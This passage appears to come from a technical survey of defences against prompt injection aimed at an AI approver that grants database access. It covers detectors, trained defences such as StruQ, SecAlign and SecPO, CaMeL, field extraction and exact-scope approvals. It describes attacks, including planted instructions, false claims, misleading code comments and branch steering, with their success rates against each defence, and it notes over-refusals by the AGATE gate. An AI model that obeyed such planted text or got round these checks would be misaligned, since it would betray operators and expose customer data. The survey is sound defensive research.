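A detector is a separate model that checks the text before the approver receives it. Developers usually make one by training a small classifier on harmless prompts and known attacks. DataSentinel instead gives a model the untrusted text and a secret word to repeat. If the model fails to repeat the word, DataSentinel rejects the text, because something in it has apparently diverted the model from the task.

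Detectors can also reject honest requests. For example, one might flag a contractor's note asking the reviewer to disregard an earlier request that the new one replaces. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences often react to trigger words, to the position of a sentence or to its topic. A defence with a high rejection rate for attacks can therefore also refuse a lot of harmless text.

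A trained approver can make a similar mistake without refusing anything. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that a model shouldn't obey instruction-like text in its data, but shouldn't suppress that text when the task requires it. For example, the contractor might quote the project manager's instruction to test the migration on live records because that instruction is the reason for the request.

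### Training models to rank or ignore instructions

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, introduced in 2024, ranks messages by source. The operator's system message comes first, then the user's message, then the output of tools, and models are trained to follow the higher-ranking source when messages conflict. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides newer training data for frontier models. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), earlier research showed that claims of expertise could override the hierarchy in deployed models.

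The ranking also depends on how the company assembles the prompt. If software inserts the justification into the operator's message, the contractor's text gets the same rank as the operator's instructions.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) presents a version with two levels, instructions and data. Software builds the input in three sections, for the operator's instruction, the untrusted data and the model's answer. Reserved tokens mark the start of each section. The software removes any copies of these tokens from the data, repeating the search until none remain, so the contractor can't forge a boundary.

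The model then has to learn what the boundaries mean. Chen and colleagues left about half of their ordinary training examples unchanged and added a second instruction to the data section of the rest, sometimes with text that made it look as though the first task had finished and a new one had begun. The addition never changed the correct answer. An equivalent training example for an approver would pair a justification containing a planted instruction with the verdict that the company's policy supports.

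This training reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less and barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. An attack that used the model's internal calculations to search for effective text still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%. Most attacks only tried to make the model print a particular word, so these rates don't directly measure how often an attack would reverse a decision.

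*SecAlign* (2024) kept the separation between instructions and data but trained the model on pairs of answers to attacked inputs. One answer follows the operator's instruction, the other follows the planted one, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Software can create the attacked inputs by joining existing examples, so nobody has to label them by hand. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign originally reduced the success rate of even the strongest attacks to near zero, then presents new attacks designed to break it.

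### Why success against fixed attacks says little

A test with fixed attacks measures what share of a list of known texts gets past a defence, but an attacker needs only one that works. If one text in 200 gets through, the measured success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who finds that text may succeed every time. The list also tends to resemble the examples that developers used to build the defence.

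In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, in which attackers could revise their texts. Fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also beat three detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. They bypassed StruQ and DataSentinel in every case tested.

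On a subset of the tests, an automated search got past the defences in 69% of scenarios, while the participants in an online competition collectively got past them in every scenario.

These attackers were stronger than the contractor is likely to be. They had large computing budgets, and their automated attacks on detectors could use the detector's confidence score from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The contractor would usually get far less feedback, but could download some of these detectors and models and practise on them in private.

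*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on the same 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions and summarising documents. The attacker planted instructions for a small model, Qwen3-4B, to add things like phishing links, advertisements or false error messages. In the adaptive attack, another model revised the instruction based on how the defence had responded. The table shows averages in percent. The first column of numbers is the score on ordinary tasks without an attack.

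| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74 | 72 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | Cleans the text | 74 | 4 | 86 |
| DataFilter | Cleans the text | 63 | 22 | 58 |
| PromptArmor | A language model removes commands | 74 | 58 | 92 |
| SecAlign++ | Trained model | 58 | 7 | 21 |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 55 | 12 | 45 |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 66 | 25 | 92 |
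| PIGuard | Detector | 72 | 22 | 79 |
| Attention Tracker | Detector | 15 | 0 | 1 |

PISanitizer's results are excellent in the first two columns of numbers but worse in the others. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but it also rejected so much honest text that the system became almost useless. SecAlign++ worked best among the practical options, although it lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks by more than a fifth.

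Geng and colleagues also tried an undisguised planted instruction on larger models without adding a defence. It succeeded 92% of the time with GPT-4o, 76% with GPT-4o mini, 70% with GPT-5 and 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced all four, but the figures suggest that hierarchy training alone didn't solve the problem.

### Training on stronger attacks

The best published result for training comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *SecPO*, which has the same lead author as StruQ. They identify two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign: its training attacks are too easy, and its objective compares the trained model with a bad example.

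To see the second problem, let *M* measure how strongly a model prefers the safe answer to the hijacked one:

*M* = log [P(safe answer) / P(hijacked answer)]

*M* is zero if the two are equally likely, and negative if the hijacked answer is more likely. Meta-SecAlign's training minimises

−log σ(β × [*M*(trained model, attacked input) − *M*(original model, attacked input)])

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. SecPO changes only the last term:

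−log σ(β × [*M*(trained model, attacked input) − *M*(original model, clean input)])

Suppose the original model has an *M* of −40 under attack and +40 on the clean input, and training has so far raised the value under attack to 0. The model is still as likely to give the hijacked answer as the safe one. Yet Meta-SecAlign's loss has already fallen to 0.02, because 0 is far above the original −40, so training now changes the model very little. SecPO's loss is still about 4, because 0 is far below the original model's +40 on the clean input.

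To make the training attacks harder, Chen and colleagues had a second model search for effective instructions, with up to 240 attempts per example against the current version of the model being trained. They ran this search while training a small Llama model, then reused the resulting attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the larger model's results in percent. The first three rows are attack success rates, so lower is better.

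| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on agents | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive attacks on agents, up to 800 attempts each | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| Fixed attacks on the same subject as the task | 58.8 | 55.1 | 12.3 |
| Score on ordinary tasks, average of six benchmarks | 88.9 | 88.4 | 89.1 |

In a separate adaptive test, training against stronger attacks reduced the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new objective reduced it to 13.3%. The defended model did about as well as the undefended one on ordinary agent tasks, including some where it had to change its plans because of information in untrusted text.

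The third row is the most relevant to approvals. In one of its cases, a model had to diagnose a patient, and the planted text was an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a command to approve an access request concerns the question the operator asked, so it doesn't stand out as a change of subject.

The adaptive result comes from seven successes in only 80 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 17%. SecPO raised the median cost of a successful attack from $2.56 to $13.20, but even $13.20 is trivial to someone who wants to copy a customer database.

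Chen and colleagues trained and tested the model with its reasoning switched off, and assumed that software correctly labels which text is untrusted. Their training also teaches the model to leave planted instructions out of its answer, so an approver trained this way could ignore an attempted fraud without reporting it. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the task. In 75 of 140 such successes on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's real task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

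### Testing whether the text caused the action

AttriGuard, developed by He and colleagues, checks whether untrusted text caused an agent's proposed action, rather than trying to recognise commands in the text. A separate model rewrites the text to keep the facts but remove much of its power to direct the agent. For example, a demand to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for a report to be sent. AttriGuard then runs the same step again with the rewritten text. If the agent no longer proposes an equivalent action, AttriGuard treats the original text as the cause and blocks the action.

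No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard in the main tests. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 with Llama 3.3 70B. On the same cases with Gemini, they succeeded 30% of the time against PromptArmor and 52% against PIGuard. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 attempts per case produced no more successes against AttriGuard with Gemini. The second run roughly tripled the time per task.

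All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a website for more information can be a sensible part of many tasks, so the attacker could replace the command with a mild suggestion, and the agent still visited the site after the rewriting.

The company wants the justification to affect the verdict, so if an approval disappears when the text is weakened, it may have depended on a command or on a good reason. He and colleagues exclude attacks that only change a model's written output, such as a biased paper review, and cases where the user has authorised the untrusted text to determine the action. A version of their method for approvals might still catch a verdict that depended on a commanding tone, but it would probably miss a false claim, because the rewriting preserves what the text says happened.

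### Commands and false claims under the same defences

Geng and colleagues tested the eight defences against planted instructions and against false information that supported a wrong answer, using the same set of factual questions for both. Few other tests measure both problems. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Fixed command | Adaptive command | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
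| None | 68 | 100 | 81 |
| PISanitizer | 5 | 92 | 67 |
| DataFilter | 33 | 82 | 78 |
| PromptArmor | 62 | 98 | 82 |
| SecAlign++ | 5 | 8 | 58 |
| DataSentinel | 23 | 37 | 44 |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 99 | 74 |
| PIGuard | 23 | 87 | 81 |

The eighth defence, Attention Tracker, let through only 1% of the false information, but it scored zero on the same questions without an attack.

The difference between commands and false information is clearest with SecAlign++. It stopped nearly all the commands, even adaptive ones, but false information still misled the model more than half the time. DataSentinel roughly halved the success of false information, although *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* argues that its design means it cannot flag a text that contains only a false claim. DataSentinel also lowered the score on clean questions from 91% to 80%, so false alarms may explain part of its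 effect on false information.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* compared the two kinds of attack without adding a defence. Orders to override the task never worked on the most robust model, a version of Claude Sonnet, but attempts to replace true information with false worked 45% of the time. For GPT-4o, the rates were 30% and 100%. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two kinds, because some of the texts giving false information also told the model to correct a supposed error, which is partly an instruction.

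Text that misstates the rules, like the planted text that altered job requirements in the hiring experiments, can also get around defences against commands. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) had models classify emails and comments, and planted false criteria without ordering any particular verdict. With Qwen3-4B, a warning in the prompt cut the success rate of a command-based attack on toxic-comment detection from 55.2% to 7.5%, but cut that of false criteria only from 89.9% to 85.4%. Liu and colleagues report that false criteria can also get past StruQ and SecAlign.

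None of these tests used real approval requests, and Geng and colleagues' comparison predates SecPO, so SecPO's effect on false claims is unknown. Chen and colleagues leave misleading information as an open problem and note that it can deceive people too. Their training gives little reason to expect an improvement, because the safe and hijacked answers in each pair differ in whose instruction they follow, not in whether they accept a false claim.

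## Tests of defences that limit what the approver reads and decides

A company can also keep the same model and change the system around it, so that the contractor's wording never reaches the approver, or so that approval alone isn't enough to open the customer database.

### Withholding claims that the approver can't check

Code reviewers and Claude Code's approver don't need the requester's explanation because they can inspect the code or the action itself, but an approver for the customer database needs at least some of that explanation.

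*ALIBI* tested less drastic options in code review. Its attacker added false comments to 125 programs with a common memory error, and revised the comments up to five times after reading the reasoning of the AI detector that checked the code. The simplest defence was an instruction in the prompt to distrust comments. A stricter version also told the detector to reach a verdict from the code before considering any comment. Another version moved that first verdict into a separate call, in which the detector saw the code without comments. The table shows, for each detector, the percentage of flaws found without the comments that the attack made it miss.

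| Detector | No defence | Told to distrust comments | Told to judge the code first | Separate analysis without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4 | 93.9 | 91.3 | 49.6 |
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| VulTrial | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 96.2 |

Instructions helped only Vul-RAG. The outputs of OpenVul and VulTrial often labelled a comment as untrusted and later repeated it as fact. The separate analysis protected VulnLLM-R completely but did almost nothing for VulTrial, in which several models debate the verdict and one is assigned to defend the code. Models later in the debate could use the false comment to overturn the clean analysis, so isolation evidently works only if no later step can overturn its result.

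The last defence used a separate model to remove every comment that it couldn't confirm from the visible code. Only 0.4% to 2.8% of the attack comments got past it, depending on the detector. These per-comment rates make the defence look stronger than it would by the table's measure, which counts an attack as successful if any of ten kinds of comment worked. If ten comments each had an independent 2.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 22% of the time. The attacker also never revised a comment to beat the filter. Every program in the test had a flaw, so the results can't show how many false alarms the filter would cause by deleting honest comments.

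The filter needs code to compare the text against. The rest of an access request confirms almost none of the justification, so the same filter would delete nearly all of the justification. The company has to keep the contractor's claims in a form that can't contain instructions, and check them against sources outside the request.

### Extracting fixed fields

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the dual-LLM pattern, a design from April 2023 that splits an AI assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never reads the quarantined model's output and refers to it by a label. For example, it can tell ordinary software to show the user the text labelled "summary 1".

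An approver has to know something about the request, so it needs a variant in which the quarantined model fills in a short form. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for ranking job applicants, in which a separate model reduces each résumé to entries such as years of experience and highest degree. The ranking uses only those entries, and a field that accepts only a number can't carry an instruction to rank the applicant first.

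The form for the contractor's justification might have three boxes. The first records the purpose, chosen from six options. The second records whether the work needs live customer records (yes, no or not stated). The third records whether the contractor claims that the project manager has agreed (yes or no). Software rejects any other answer, so the approver can receive only 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 different messages, whatever the contractor writes.

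Unlike defences that pass the free text to the approver, this one lets the company test its approver on all 36 possible messages before using it. An attacker can still search for wording that fools the extraction model, but can no longer tune the wording to the approver. The company could even write the 36 answers itself and do without a second model.

The boxes have to restrict what the quarantined model can write in them. If one allows a free-text summary, the model can copy a planted instruction into it, and the approver will read the instruction after all.

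### CaMeL and its successors

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a different weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes may get that model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there, although it never read a planted instruction.

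Their answer, in 2025, was CaMeL. The privileged model writes a short program for the whole task before any model reads untrusted text. As the program runs, software tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value. The researchers call these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's tokens, they don't carry a right to use a file. A rule can then restrict email to trusted addresses. An address from the meeting notes fails this test, and the software can ask the user what to do. Willison notes that someone has to write and maintain such rules, and that too many questions can lead to approval fatigue.

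Few attacks succeed against CaMeL, but the share of ordinary tasks it completes varies a lot between tests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the same benchmark, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

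In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, dividing the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents and running 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. CaMeL cut the rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but no attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without it, so these attacks were too weak to show what CaMeL would add to a strong model.

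In each of the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent treated a web page as untrusted data but then pasted text from it into its instructions to a second agent, which obeyed the text as if a user had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and used software to keep untrusted values out of the instruction channel. After this change, no attack succeeded. An approver that receives a free-text summary of the justification has the same problem as the second agent.

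On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two-channel version lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Much of the difficulty comes from planning before any results are available. For example, the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before the tool runs, so the researchers had to describe every output format in advance.

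Planning in advance, without seeing what will appear, is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out branches for whatever might appear, and their system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) merged five candidate plans into one and completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for the earlier system. This should be much less of a problem for access approval, because every request follows the same few steps.

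Software can also check a plan for missing steps before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and tests each path against rules. One rule requires the incident response team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path leaves out the approval, the checker reports that path and the planner tries again. A company could use the same kind of rule to require a manager's approval on every path that ends in database access. The check guarantees that the plan includes the approval step, but the manager can still make a bad decision.

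### Why a false value survives

Nikolaou and colleagues write that in CaMeL, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter a stored value. This severely limits someone who wants an email assistant to steal files, but it limits the contractor only slightly, because an approval depends on that kind of value.

Foerster and colleagues call the remaining attack "branch steering". In their example, an agent clicks on a fake cookie notice in an advertisement because its plan already includes a branch for closing cookie notices. The attacker adds no step to the plan and only influences which branch the agent takes. An approver's plan includes a branch that grants access, so the contractor only has to steer the approver into that branch.

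Extraction does achieve something, which a formula makes clearer. With extraction, the decision depends on the contractor's text only through the fields:

decision = *g*(*E*(text), records)

*E* is the extraction step, and *g* is the step that turns the fields and the company's records into a verdict. A planted instruction can at most make *E* return the most favourable fields. If an ordinary sentence can also produce those fields, a contractor could get the same result by lying. Extraction therefore makes a planted instruction no more effective than a false claim, but it does not make false claims less effective. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation in the résumé case, where an applicant can still trick the quarantined model into reporting too many years of experience.

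They also propose the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Taken strictly, this would rule out approvals based on a justification, but a company can come close to following it by using records to settle every question where the contractor could gain by lying.

### Checking claims against the organisation's records

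The simplest such check is the ticket lookup from the original request, limited to the parts of the ticket that the contractor can't change.

*Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) proposes justification tokens for approvals that aren't in a ticket, for use in automated systems that test and release software. A trusted system issues a token when someone approves a change or declares an emergency. The token is a small record of a reference number, a status, the approver, the time of issue, an expiry time and a reason, digitally signed so that software can detect a forgery. The program that requests access attaches the token, and fixed rules check its status and expiry. If the token passes, the program receives access for 15 minutes at a time. If a manager withdraws the approval, the current access continues until it expires, and the system doesn't renew it.

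The sample rules never use the reason included in the token. They use only the facts in the token that a trusted system supplies, such as the approval's status, so the token serves as a verified attribute in place of a justification.

Avirneni's paper proposes a design but doesn't test it. It lists forged tokens as a risk if a company sets up the signing badly. Some of its sample rules check only that an approval exists and hasn't expired, not what it was for, so a contractor with a genuine approval for one database could perhaps use it to open another.

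### Approvals that cover one exact request

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that it matters what an approval covers, using software to check every step of the proof. In one example, Alice's email agent needs her approval for each message. If her approval permits the next message whatever it contains, a planted instruction can make the agent send her private data to the attacker. The approval is then used up, so her real reply never goes out. If the approval covers only the exact reply she saw, the agent can't send anything else.

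The second arrangement is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who can also observe their timing might learn whether the private data is identical to Alice's reply. Dongol's proofs cover information leaks but not attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything. An improper grant of access belongs to the second group, so the proofs support exact approvals for the contractor only by analogy.

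*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea in working software by placing a gate between AI agents and their tools. No model takes part in the gate's decisions. When a person approves a request, the gate stores a code computed from the tool and all its settings, so changing the recipient or the amount requires a new approval. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses, though one use would be safer for a database grant. Operators can also approve a class of requests in advance, with limits on the amount per request and in total. A statement in a document that someone has approved a request never counts as an approval.

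In one test, an agent had to process two refunds if the user had given standing permission, and a file in its memory falsely stated that the user had. AGATE refused because it had no record of a grant. In this run, the operator had approved no tools in advance. If the operator has broadly allowed the refund tool, the authorisation check passes automatically, and only a separate check on where the data came from can stop a refund. Across 12 business scenarios, AGATE refused 11 requests for lack of authority when the operator had allowed no tools in advance, and five when the operator had allowed 22 tools. One attack can lead to several refusals, so these numbers don't measure how many attacks AGATE prevented.

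The check on data was easier to evade. In a mailbox clean-up task, AGATE blocked a permanent deletion because its details matched an untrusted file. The agent then rewrote the details, and a later request for a simulated deletion passed the check.

AGATE also interfered with legitimate work. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, it refused at least one action. Five of the eight refusals involved text that the agent had good reason to reuse. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tasks failed as a result. In another test, four false refusals came from scanning the agents' descriptions and justifications, which repeated text that the agents had just read. These refusals disappeared when the researchers limited the scan to the parts of each request that affect the resulting action.

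Zhang and colleagues leave several tests of exact approvals to future work, including tests with changed recipients, used-up grants and requests split into smaller ones. They also acknowledge that if a request has several recipients, a grant approved in advance for one of them may cover the whole request.

### Limits that the model can't raise

A company can also decide in advance how much any approval may give away. If every limit is a number, software can calculate the length of a grant as

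days granted = min(days requested, limit for the role, days left on the ticket, days the approver allows)

The approver can shorten the grant, or refuse it by allowing zero days. It can't extend the grant beyond the other three numbers, however persuasive the justification is. The same method works for the number of records or the size of a refund.

The numbers must come from a source the requester can't influence. Bertram's workflow didn't meet this condition, because a model took the refund amount from the customer's own email. AGATE applies a grant with an amount limit only if it can read the amount from the request itself.

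Dongol compared agents that give up the ability to send messages at different points in a task, and only those that gave it up before the first untrusted text arrived were safe in every case the proofs cover. This suggests that software should fix the limits on an approver before any model reads the justification.

Limits on single requests also encourage people to split large requests into smaller ones. Twenty refunds of $500 cost as much as one of $10,000. AGATE can cap the total under one grant but doesn't add up amounts across separately issued grants, so a company would need to keep its own running total for each requester.

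### The contractor's request, redesigned

Suppose the company rebuilds its approval process using these defences. The contractor still writes a justification and asks for 30 days' read access to the customer database, which holds records on a million customers.

1. Software checks the account. If anyone has reset its password or second factor in the past two days, the software postpones the request and sends a warning to the phone number that was on file before the reset.
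2. Software looks up the ticket. It accepts only a ticket that the project manager opened and assigned to this contractor. The ticket covers one batch of 20,000 customers and ends in 12 days, so these become the limits.
3. A model without tools reads the justification and fills in the three boxes for purpose, live records and the manager's agreement.
4. The AI approver receives the boxes, the contractor's role, the type of work on the ticket and the limits. It can refuse, shorten the access or send the request to a person.
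5. If the contractor doesn't need live records, software provides a copy with the personal details replaced. If the contractor does, or the justification leaves it unclear, the company's own system asks the project manager, showing the account, the batch and the number of days from its records.
6. Software opens the database only if the manager's answer matches this exact request. The answer works once, and the access ends by itself.

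In the fifth step, the company can accept an answer that altered data will do, because a thief gains nothing by saying so. If the answer would lead to real customer data, it goes to someone who may know whether it is true.

| Request | Account and ticket | Extraction and AI approver | Project manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest request for live records | Match | No objection | Confirms | 12 days' access to one batch |
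| Planted instruction, no assigned ticket | No match | Never run | Not asked | Refused |
| Planted instruction, genuine ticket | Match | May return the most favourable fields | Sees an ordinary request | Depends on the manager |
| False claim that the manager has agreed | Match | Pass on the claim | Says no | Refused |
| False claim that the work needs live records | Match | Pass on the claim | May believe it | Possible improper access to one batch |
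| Stolen account, recent reset | Postponed | Not yet run | Not yet asked | Real contractor gets a warning |
| Stolen account, no reset | Match | No objection | Sees a real colleague on a real project | Probable improper access to one batch |

The planted instruction never reaches the approver in either case. If there is no assigned ticket, the request fails before any model reads it. If the ticket is genuine, the instruction can distort the entries in the three boxes, but falsely recording the manager's agreement there has no effect, because the software waits for the manager's own answer. The company should still keep the original text and search it for commands, because an attempted fraud would not be visible in the three boxes.

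The false claim about live records is harder to stop. No database shows whether a test needs them, so the extraction model passes the claim on and the approver has no grounds to dispute it. The manager can stop it only by reading the request and understanding the migration well enough to object. Otherwise there is still a serious breach, but the dishonest contractor gets access to the records of at most 20,000 customers for 12 days, instead of a million for 30.

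A stolen account defeats most of the design, because the thief inherits the contractor's role, ticket and limits. The two-day wait would catch someone who had the help desk reset the password and second factor, like the caller in Clorox's complaint, but not a thief with the contractor's unlocked laptop. The manager could phone the contractor to confirm, but has little reason to, since the request fits the assigned work. If the contractor already has access, the thief doesn't need to request it, which is a good reason to grant access only for short periods.

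Refusals in this design give an attacker less useful information than those in the code-review experiments, where the attacker learned from the reviewer's reasons how to write a better description. The company can tell a contractor that the ticket isn't assigned to them. Rewriting the justification won't change that, but an honest contractor can get the assignment corrected.

This combination is hypothetical, and the tests described above cover only some of its parts, mostly in other settings. Its weakest part is probably the assumption that the ticket system is reliable. If managers let contractors open tickets in their name to save time, most of the protection disappears.

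### Delay, rejected requests and work for people

The extra model call adds very little delay. Tallam and Miller put a GPT-4 request at one to two seconds, though that figure comes from older models, and a single justification needs only one extraction. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much AGATE slows an agent down, but fixed checks of this kind are normally fast. Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the project manager, which could take anywhere from a few minutes to a weekend.

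People also have to do more of the work. In the earlier invented figures, about 101 of every 1,000 requests have no matching ticket. If the company sends these to a person instead of refusing them, reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. If half of the other 899 need live records and the manager spends two minutes on each, that adds 15 hours. Only about one of the 101 requests without a ticket is malicious, so the person reviewing them will approve honest requests almost all day. Anthropic's testers seemed to stop paying attention in the same situation.

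The company could save time by having the manager approve once per ticket instead of once per request. But that approval would then cover every request on the ticket, so a thief who took over the account could make more requests without anyone asking the manager again. A reasonable compromise might be one approval per ticket for small extracts and a separate approval for each larger one.

These defences cause the most problems for unusual requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a system with a fixed list of permitted requests will block honest ones that its developers didn't think of. In the redesigned process, a contractor investigating a suspected billing fraud may find that none of the six purposes fits. An "other" option that always sends the request to a person solves this but adds work. Extraction also discards useful detail. If the contractor writes that only the Belgian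 customers are needed, none of the three boxes can record that, and the contractor gets more data than necessary.

Emergencies are the hardest case. Avirneni recommends refusing access by default when the approval system is down, which protects the data but could leave a broken billing system unrepaired overnight. The alternative is an emergency route with fewer checks, but the forged police requests show that such routes attract impostors. Avirneni's tokens partly solve this problem. The company's incident system can issue a temporary token when it detects a failure or an incident manager declares one, so the contractor can't get access just by saying the matter is urgent.
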